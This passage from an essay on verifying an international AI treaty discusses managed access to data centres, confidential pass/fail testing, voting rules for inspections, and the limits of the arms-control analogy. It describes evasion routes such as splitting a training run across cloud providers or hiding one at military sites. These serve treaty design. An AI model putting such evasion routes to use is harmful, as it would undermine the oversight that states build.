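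Under the US-China version, only the two powers would have a right to everything the technical body receives, so other members could not check an American accusation against China or a Chinese one against the United States. Publishing a daily total of each site's computation, without any code or data, would let other governments notice a large discrepancy while revealing much less than the full records would.

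Even a good network would cover only the sites states had declared. Settling a dispute over an undeclared warehouse would still depend on intelligence, informants and an inspection.

### Secrets in a data centre

At a chemical plant, the host can often cover a secret machine while inspectors test for a banned substance, but in a data centre the file that inspectors need to examine may itself be the secret. Managed access would have to protect the training code, personal records in the data, customers' conversations, military or intelligence work, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

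*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI systems might help states keep their treaty commitments, calls the general problem a "security-transparency tradeoff". Baker and colleagues propose to reduce it by running tests on computers that release only the result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Both sides would check the machine and the test program before the host entered its code, data and model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions.

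A bare "fail" would also leave the council unable to tell whether the operator had trained a forbidden model or made a paperwork mistake, and the accused state could claim the program was wrong. The treaty should therefore set out how inspectors can get more detail. They might first learn the number of operations and the dates, then see the relevant part of the code, and examine the full records only if doubts remained. Each step would increase the risk of a leak, since even a few kilobytes could reveal a valuable algorithm.

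Military data centres are the hardest case. The US-China version allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which makes them an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues explain that training, with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A government that will not show inspectors its work could therefore accept slow cables between its chips, which inspectors could check without opening any files.

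The list of declared sites is sensitive too, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Most members of an AI treaty would not have enough weapons to retaliate, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, which told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues cite that exchange when they play down the danger.

### When the suspect is a company

An AI treaty would bind governments, but private companies train many of the largest models. Under the US-China version, a state must not "permit" any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the training limits. It is unclear whether a government that knew nothing about a company's secret training run has permitted it.

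Baker and colleagues suggest judging a violation by who reports it. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a forbidden run before foreign inspectors do. Suspicion falls on the company that ordered the run if the provider or government reports it, but a provider or government that stays silent may be complicit. This gives governments a reason to watch their companies, but they also need a reason to report what they find. The draft already requires a state to report and halt an illegal run, but has no provision protecting a state that does so from penalties. It should treat a prompt report and halt as compliance, at least when the government had taken reasonable steps to prevent the run.

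Governments would also need the legal power to get information from companies. In 1998, a year after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the US Congress passed a law to apply it to American companies. If a government had to go to court for a company's records, it could easily miss a five-day deadline. Members of an AI treaty would need laws in place from the start that require companies to keep records and hand them over within a day or two.

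One run can also involve several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. An accuser could send a separate complaint to each government, but each could answer truthfully about its own part and leave the others to explain the rest. A joint answer from all the governments involved would cover the whole run.

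A company could also divide a run between cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank transactions to keep each one below the reporting limit. A company would have to divide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into more than 100 pieces to escape the draft's approval rules. The paper discusses as a model the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's performance. Shared customer checks could help cloud providers spot the pieces, but reviews between governments would be too slow to settle an urgent dispute.

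AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also complicate the question of who is responsible. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states should be legally responsible for the agents they deploy, but it does not address agents that belong to private companies. For a dispute over a training run, the simplest rule is that the state where the chips are located is responsible, whether a person or an agent started the run.

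### Approval, veto or a vote to stop

The voting rules differ in how much support an accuser needs. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead if 11 of the 41 council members, or 27 percent, decline to stop it. Under the test ban, 59 percent of the council must vote for an inspection. The book version of MIRI's draft requires 53 percent, and the US-China version requires 100 percent.

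*Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets the council decide by majority, but it also requires two thirds of the council to be present, so six of the 15 members could prevent a vote by staying away. Under the chemical convention, absences help the accuser because an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty should likely use the same rule, with a short time limit for the vote, such as 24 hours.

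If the council had only two members, a vote to stop an inspection would never pass, because the accuser would not vote against its own request. Each power could therefore inspect the other at will. New START shows that rival powers can accept inspections without a vote if the number is limited, since it gave each side up to 18 a year. MIRI's draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each state. Within that limit, the United States and China could each have the right to inspect the other perhaps ten times a year without asking permission.

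New START's inspections took place at bases the two sides had declared, and states would find a right to enter undeclared sites much harder to accept. Strict rules on managed access would help, as would a clear consequence for refusal. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state that kept inspectors out could then no longer claim to be in full compliance.

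Decisions about penalties should need more support than decisions to inspect. A mistaken inspection disrupts the host's work for some days, whereas a mistaken finding of a violation could lead to the host losing its chips or being attacked. The test-ban treaty makes this distinction, but the book version requires a simple majority for both. In the US-China version, neither power will vote to condemn itself, so it would help to give all members the inspectors' factual report and let them draw their own conclusions.

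### Frivolous requests

Making inspections easier to obtain would also make them easier to abuse. A state could use them to collect industrial secrets or interrupt a rival's work, and MIRI's drafts set no penalty for such abuse. But if an accused state could block a request by calling it abusive, every guilty state would do so.

Hearing claims of abuse only after the inspection can solve much of this problem. Before the inspection, the director-general should check only whether the request names a site, a suspected breach and the reasons for suspicion. If the accused then argues that the request was abusive and the council agrees, it could make the accuser pay the costs or suspend its right to make further requests. An inspection that finds nothing should not be enough for a penalty, because the accuser may have made an honest mistake or the host may have moved the chips. The council should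 look for fabricated evidence, or for facts that the accuser knew and left out.

Each state also needs a limit on how many inspections it can request, so that one state cannot use up all 20. Rewards for whistleblowers need a similar safeguard, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the allegation.

States can also abuse the right to ask questions, as the disputes with Russia showed. An AI treaty should require an accuser to provide a fixed list of questions and readable copies of any documents it relies on. The accused should have to answer by a deadline, even if it has questions of its own. New evidence could justify another list with a new deadline, but should not reopen questions the accused has already answered.

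Chalmers and Wingo conclude from the chemical and biological cases that states can build confidence in private more easily than they can resolve concerns in public. An AI treaty could therefore let the accuser ask its first question privately, with the same deadline. The accuser should decide whether to do so, because a private exchange gives a guilty state time to hide evidence while nobody else is watching.

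### The case against the arms-control analogy

Changing the procedure cannot remove every difference between AI and weapons. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification, by contrast, depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside.

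Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They instead limit the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can in principle measure. This answers the objection about measurement, but the limit might allow a dangerous model trained with little computation and ban a harmless one trained with more. Inspectors could therefore prove that a state kept to the limit without proving that anyone was safer.

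A more serious difference is that models can be copied. Inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them, but they cannot confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a model. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Large-scale training still needs thousands of chips, which are much easier to count than files. That is a good reason to monitor chips, but monitoring them offers no remedy once someone has finished a forbidden model. An AI treaty therefore has to stop violations while they are in progress, which the older treaties were not designed to do.

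AI chips have many legitimate uses, as do many of the chemicals covered by the chemical convention, which requires factories to declare them and admit inspectors. But a data centre can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one far more quickly than a factory can switch products. Slow cables would help as long as training is the main danger. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That judgement has become hard to defend, because by late 2026 AI models were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. If models can make dangerous discoveries without new training, inspectors will have to examine what people use them for, which is much more intrusive.

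The limits would soon go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. To hold models to the same level, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years. A cluster of about 520 chips could then reach the limit in five days, compared with 4,700 chips before. Emergency changes by the director-general would help, but they could cause disputes, because the draft's articles on training and on changing the limits do not settle what happens to a lawful training run already under way when a limit changes.

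To slow this progress, MIRI also wants to restrict research on better algorithms and chips. This research would be harder for inspectors to check than large clusters, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check it, but warns that governments or others could misuse the tools and that people trying to evade the restrictions could learn from the paper's research. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could hold back a given capability forever. They instead see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

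The United States and China would be both the main rivals under an AI treaty and its main enforcers. Washington and Moscow were rivals too, but each had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack even after some cheating by the other. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have no such protection.

Supporters reply that a shared danger can bring enemies together, and Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis. If both powers believed that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, neither would gain by cheating. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would still have a strong reason to cheat, and better inspections could only raise the chance of catching it in time.
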